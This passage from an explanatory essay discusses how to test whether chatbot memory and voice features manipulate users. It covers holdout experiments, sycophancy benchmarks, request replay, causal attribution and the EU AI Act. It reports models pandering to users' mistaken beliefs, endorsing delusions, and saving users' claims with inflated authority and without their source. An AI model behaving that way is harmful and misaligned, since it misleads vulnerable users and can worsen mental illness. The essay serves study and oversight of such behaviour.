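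Rare illnesses are even noisier outcomes than spending. For new psychotic disorders, with a yearly risk of 27 in 100,000, the standard deviation is about 60 times the average. The required sample grows with the square of this ratio, so detecting a given percentage change in new psychotic disorders takes about 37 times as many people as detecting the same change in spending.

### When users affect one another

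All of these designs assume that giving one person a feature doesn't affect anyone in the comparison group. That may be false for chatbots. A man who spends his evenings with a voice assistant may leave his wife lonelier, even if she is in the comparison group. Users also share prompts and theories online. Suppose a memory feature raises crises from 20 to 30 per 10,000 among people who have it, and spillovers raise them from 20 to 25 among those who don't. The study would find a risk ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.5.

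A company could instead assign whole towns or schools to have memory on or off. This keeps most couples and friends in the same group, but people in the same town resemble each other, so the study needs more users. With 10,000 users per town, even a correlation of 0.001 between the outcomes of users in the same town would multiply the required sample by about 11.

Users can also affect each other through the technology. OpenAI trained the April update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users with the memory feature give agreeable answers a thumbs-up more often, the next model may become more agreeable for everybody, including the holdout. tianpan.co's *The Agent A/B Test Whose Variants Quietly Shared Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes an illustrative case in which two versions of an AI agent read and wrote the same store of memories. What each version saved helped or hurt the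 other's performance, so their results became more alike. To test two memory systems, a company would have to give each its own store.

### Who should agree to this?

Withholding memory from 1% of users for a year deprives them of something useful, but companies already make some users wait for new features. OpenAI, for example, first gave memory to a small portion of its users in February 2024. Randomly choosing who waits and tracking what happens to them adds little risk and could protect everyone else.

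Tracking users through their health records is much more intrusive and needs explicit consent. The company should ask for it before assigning anyone to a group. If it asked a year later, people who liked their chatbot's memory might be more willing to agree, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

A gentler alternative is to randomise only the default setting. Half of new users would start with memory on and half with it off, and anyone could change it. If 10% of the first group switched it off and 30% of the second switched it on, uptake would differ by 60 percentage points. The study would then need roughly three times as many people as one in which nobody changed the setting, which is reasonable given that it leaves users in control. OpenAI could still leave its safety summaries on for everyone.

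Random assignment is easiest to defend while nobody knows which group will do better. If serious harm starts to appear, the company shouldn't keep exposing people to get a more precise estimate. An independent committee could review each group's results as they come in and stop the study under rules it set in advance. OpenAI was right to reverse the GPT-4o update for everyone within days, even though this ended any chance of a long comparison. When the evidence of harm is weaker, switching a feature off for a random half of users would protect some of them and help show whether the feature is causing the harm.

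Outside researchers can rarely run such studies because they depend on companies for data. For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, the chief executive of the company behind the Cleverbot app limited the researchers to conversations from two days, about 3,000 in all, citing concern that the data could help competitors. Fréget and colleagues recruited their own participants instead, but they couldn't check how much anyone had used AI or what the AI had told them. It would be better for the company to assign the feature and record its use, and for an independent team to collect the outcomes and publish the results whatever they were.

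That team would also need a complete record of changes to the product. OpenAI's release notes for 25 April 2025 list better problem-solving, a change to when GPT-4o saves memories, and subtle changes to how it responds. OpenAI later admitted that the notes didn't contain enough information. A researcher relying on them would have had no reason to suspect that ChatGPT had just become more sycophantic.

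## From excess harm to a finding of manipulation

Suppose a company runs a flawless holdout experiment on its assistant's memory feature and finds 1.5 times as many crises among users who have the feature as among users who don't. That is good evidence that memory harms some users, but it doesn't show that memory manipulates them, because a feature can hurt people without exploiting their judgement.

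Memory could produce the same excess of crises without manipulation. It might make a chatbot so useful that people stay up late with it and sleep badly. It might lead to bad advice through an ordinary mistake, as when a model suggests a supplement because its notes leave out the user's new medication. Honest persuasion could also cause harm, for example if a model fairly summarises six months of remembered complaints about a job and the user resigns and regrets it.

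A company could test the sleep explanation by randomly limiting late-night use among people with and without the memory feature. If the feature raised the number of crises only among people without the limit, lost sleep would be a likely cause. Even then, the model might be keeping people awake by making them feel guilty about leaving, which would be manipulation.

A finding of manipulation needs evidence that a feature changes how the model behaves, that the changed behaviour exploits the user's judgement, and that this behaviour causes the harm. For example, showing that a memory feature increases both flattery and crises isn't enough, because lost sleep might have caused all the extra crises.

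### Asking the model the same question twice

Researchers can estimate how memory affects a model's reply by running the same request with and without memory. Replies vary by chance, so researchers need to run each version several times. They can't make the same comparison for a user, who lives through a given month only once.

*Recalling Too Well* does this with a benchmark called MIST, which has 598 questions on science, medicine and moral dilemmas. In a simulated earlier conversation, a user expresses a mistaken belief that bears on the question. The model then gets the question by itself, with the full conversation, or with notes made from the conversation by one of three commercial memory systems. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the wrong one that the user's belief supported.

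| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Whole earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

(The figures for the question alone reflect chance variation between runs.)

The whole conversation contains the same mistaken belief, so the belief alone can't explain the jump on moral dilemmas. The researchers mainly blame the systems' note-taking, which tends to keep the user's claim and lose the assistant's correction. When they replaced Mem0's notes with summaries of what both sides said, sycophancy on the moral dilemmas fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and scores on a separate recall test rose slightly. A result for one memory system may therefore not apply to another.

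Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern on factual questions in *MemSyco-Bench*. With no memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was sycophantic 18.7% of the time. The rate was 32.7% with the full earlier dialogue and ranged from 32.0% to 42.7% with seven memory systems. Access to the earlier conversation, in any form, accounted for much of the increase.

Their benchmark also includes requests for which the model should use what it remembers, such as requests for recommendations. These requests matter because a model that ignored every memory would avoid this kind of sycophancy but be a poor personal assistant. Telling DeepSeek to be cautious about memory made it 13 to 21 points worse at personalisation.

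*PersistBench* reports a median failure rate of 97%, but it searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and it counted a failure if any one of three replies was sycophantic. GPT-5.2's rate was 36% with one reply and 59% with three. The average failure rate for five models fell to about 30% when the memories were removed. That figure may still be too high, because the language model that graded the replies could see the memories and may have mistaken an independent opinion for pandering.

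In another check, the team replaced the memories in each test case with memories from other cases. Sycophancy rates, which had ranged from 59% to 100% across models, fell to between 6% and 42%. The failures therefore depend heavily on what the memories contain, not just on their presence.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* is closer to real use in one respect, because the agents in its benchmark, PASB, choose what to save. Later answers relied on the user's doubtful claim in 68.1% of runs in which the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs in which it hadn't. The researchers didn't randomize which claims were saved, so agents may have saved the ones they were more likely to endorse anyway. Comparing runs of the same task narrows the gap only from 32.5 to 28.4 percentage points, which suggests that differences between tasks explain little of it.

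The researchers also firmly instructed one model, MiniMax-M3, not to save such claims. In one of the two agent frameworks they tested, the share of runs in which it saved a claim fell from 22.8% to 14.2%, and the failure rate fell from 35.3% to 29.3%. If saving a claim raised the failure rate by 32.5 points, the 8.6-point drop in saving would explain only about 3 points of the 6-point drop in failures. The instruction may also have made the agent more sceptical in other ways.

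Newer models fail less often. In the same framework, GPT-6-Sol failed in 15% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 71%. But among the newest models in the study, failures were still 2.4 times as common when the agent had saved the claim. A company would need to repeat these tests with every release.

### Replaying real requests

All four benchmarks use simulated conversations, so they show that memory can change a model's replies but not how often it does so in ordinary use. A company could estimate how often by taking a random sample of real requests from users who agree to it and replaying each request with and without memory. A judge would grade the replies without knowing which ones used memory.

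For example, suppose a company replays 10,000 requests. In 80 pairs only the reply with memory is sycophantic, and in 40 only the reply without it. (These numbers are invented.) The remaining pairs provide no information about the direction of the effect, because both replies got the same grade. If memory made no difference, the 120 mismatched pairs should split about evenly, so the test statistic is

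z = (80 − 40) / √(80 + 40) ≈ 3.7

A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. Ten thousand requests are therefore enough to detect a change in behaviour of 0.4 percentage points, while detecting a small rise in a rare illness takes millions of people.

Replay can make the reply without memory look poor for reasons unrelated to manipulation. For example, a user who knows that the model remembers her may type only "the usual, please". Replay also covers only one reply at a time. If memory leads the model to agree with her on Monday, she may write something different on Tuesday, and the logs don't contain the message she would have written if the model had replied without memory.

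### Why sycophancy isn't yet manipulation

None of these benchmarks measures whether a reply changes a real person's mind, let alone whether it does so by exploiting their judgement.

Memory can also lead a model towards the truth. In a version of MIST in which the simulated user was right, notes from Mem0 led the model to correct about 87% of its initially wrong answers to moral dilemmas. The model seems to rely on its notes whether they are true or false. That is a serious fault, but it can lead to terrible advice without any manipulation, as when a doctor works from the wrong file.

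Researchers could distinguish misplaced reliance on the notes from pandering by storing the same false claim in two ways, once as the user's own belief and once as a neighbour's. A model that simply relies on its notes should follow the claim in both cases. If a model follows the claim only when it is stored as the user's belief, pandering is the better explanation.

Memory comes closer to manipulation when it makes a user's own opinion look like independent support. A man might tell a chatbot in March that his brother is probably stealing from him. If the saved note drops both the "probably" and the source, the chatbot may tell him in June that some missing money fits his brother's history of theft. He could reasonably take this as a second opinion, although it only repeats his own suspicion. In 38.8% of runs in the PASB experiments, agents saved a user's claim with more authority than the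 user had given it, and in 25.0% they dropped its source.

Researchers could test whether this misleads people by randomly giving volunteers a reply with or without memory, on a fairly harmless topic, and then telling them where the reply came from. If many people reject the reply once they learn that it repeated their own view, it probably influenced them by misleading them about its source, since good evidence should usually remain convincing.

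Connecting the behaviour to harm would require a further experiment with three groups: no memory, ordinary memory, and memory whose notes preserve doubts and corrections. Suppose these groups had 20, 30 and 21 crises per 10,000 people, and that people in both memory groups spent the same amount of time using the chatbot and slept equally well. The way ordinary memory handles users' beliefs would then be the most likely cause of most of the extra crises. Detecting the difference between 30 and 21 crises per 10,000 would require about 49,000 people per group.

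### What would a voice test hold fixed?

A similar test is harder for voice because voice changes both what the model receives and what the user hears. A spoken request can include hesitation, anger or crying that a transcript leaves out.

To test whether the model replies differently to speech than to text, a company could submit the same request as a recording and as a transcript, keep the model, instructions and memories the same, and compare the text of the replies. It could also have actors speak the request once calmly and once tearfully. Gentler words for a tearful user may be appropriate, but extra flattery or pressure to keep talking would be a bad sign. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* cites early work on sycophancy in audio models.

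To find out whether the sound of a voice itself influences people, the company would instead keep the model's words the same. It could randomly assign people to read a reply, hear it in a flat voice or hear it in a warm voice, and then compare what they believe and do. The two voices should speak at the same speed. Reading is usually faster than listening, so a comparison with text can keep either the number of words or the time spent the same, but not both.

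GPT-Live is especially hard to test with recordings because it can respond while the user is still talking. A murmured "mhmm" may encourage someone to say more, so the rest of an old recording no longer fits the conversation. The company could instead randomly switch these murmurs off in live conversations with people who have agreed to take part.

### Did the feature cause this person's crisis?

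Good evidence that a feature manipulates and harms people still leaves open whether it harmed a particular person. The usual starting point is the probability of causation, the chance that someone who had the feature and came to harm would not have done so without it. If RR is the risk ratio,

probability of causation = 1 − 1/RR

Suppose 100 million people use an AI with memory, and 27,000 of them would develop a psychotic disorder within a year even without it. If memory raises the risk by 10%, there will be 29,700 cases, and the extra 2,700 would be a public health disaster. Yet for any one of the 29,700 people, the formula gives a probability of only 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%, that memory caused the disorder.

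In many civil courts, a claimant has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Under this formula, the risk ratio must be above 2 to meet that standard. A company could therefore cause thousands of illnesses even though every individual claim fell well short of it.

The formula depends on several assumptions, including that the risk ratio is free of confounding. In the earlier illustration of heavy voice users, the ratio was 1.97 although voice had caused no crises, so the formula would give 49% when the correct answer was zero.

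Another assumption is that the feature never prevents a case. If memory caused 10,000 cases and prevented 7,300, the total would still be 29,700, but the probability of causation would be 10,000/29,700, or 34%. In 2000 Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published bounds that don't need this assumption. If p₁ is the risk with the feature and p₀ the risk without it, and there is no confounding, the probability lies between

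max(0, 1 − p₀/p₁) and min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

For a rare outcome the upper bound is 1, so the probability in the illustration could be anywhere from 9% to 100%. At 100%, memory would have caused all 29,700 cases and prevented all 27,000 that would have occurred without it, which is hard to believe. But because 9% is only the lower bound, a risk ratio below 2 doesn't prove that causation was unlikely.

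The formula also misses people who fell ill sooner because of memory. Someone who fell ill in March because of memory, but would otherwise have fallen ill in October, counts as a case for that year either way, despite losing seven months of health.

Finally, an average may not describe any individual. In the earlier illustration of susceptible users, a 10% overall rise came entirely from a doubled risk among 2% of people. The probability of causation would then be 50% for a susceptible person who fell ill and zero for anyone else who did.

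A chat log can help show which kind of case this is, because it may show whether the belief came before the first conversation, who first suggested it, whether the model challenged it, and whether the user mentioned the model's advice when acting on it. Even if the belief clearly came first, the chatbot may have made an existing illness worse, as in many of the clinical cases.

Investigators could use population data to judge how much weight such details deserve. Suppose a second group of 100 million people uses the model without memory and has 27,000 cases, including 2,700 in which the model endorsed a delusion in the logs before the person fell ill. In the memory group, 4,320 cases have this pattern. The risk ratio for cases with the pattern is 1.6, which raises the probability of causation from 9% to 37.5%. This assumes that memory didn't simply add endorsements to cases that would have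 happened anyway.

No log records what would have happened to the user if the model had responded differently. Replaying the conversation without memory might show that the model would have challenged the belief in June, but the user might have accepted the challenge, ignored it, or found agreement in an online forum.

### The test in the EU AI Act

European law also uses a counterfactual. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The technique must seriously weaken people's ability to make an informed choice and lead them to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken".

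In its guidelines on the bans, the European Commission requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. An excess of crises among people using the memory feature wouldn't meet this requirement, because it doesn't identify a technique.

The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they get good ratings in training. But the ban doesn't apply to incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent likely significant harm.

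The standard of proof is lower than in a typical claim for damages. The effects need not have fully occurred if there is enough evidence that they are likely. An authority therefore wouldn't have to prove that memory caused a particular user's breakdown, and a 9% probability of causation shouldn't by itself defeat its case.

A finding of manipulation would depend partly on whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The guidelines exclude harm from outside factors that a provider can't foresee or control, such as unknown events in a user's personal life that lead to depression. But a company would struggle to use this defence if it had replayed requests, found that memory made its model endorse delusions, and done nothing.

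The word "decision" could be hard to apply to slow psychological harm. Stopping medication or sending money to a fraudster is clearly a decision, but developing psychosis isn't. The Commission does, however, include effects on how people form beliefs, and recognises that psychological harm can build up over time. It normally considers the average person in the affected group, but allows authorities to look at specific individuals when manipulation is highly personalised or harms vulnerable people. Looking at individuals is important for harms that don't show up in an average.

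Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require proof that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. A long-term mental impairment can count as a disability. Loneliness doesn't count as a social situation under this provision, but exploiting it could still violate Article 5(1)(a).

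The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation. Companies that violate the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission's AI Office began enforcing parts of the Act on 2 August 2026. It handles banned practices in systems whose provider also makes the underlying model (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). These should include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. National authorities handle most other systems.

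No authority seems to have announced a case against a chatbot under the manipulation ban. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes them as covering model safety, security, monitoring after release, and copyright. Two bans that took effect on 2 December cover non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

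The AI Office may be able to examine memory or voice without a case under Article 5. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must also address harmful manipulation as a large-scale risk, and that the Office can request technical documents and run its own evaluations. The Office could use these powers to request the results of replay tests or run some itself.
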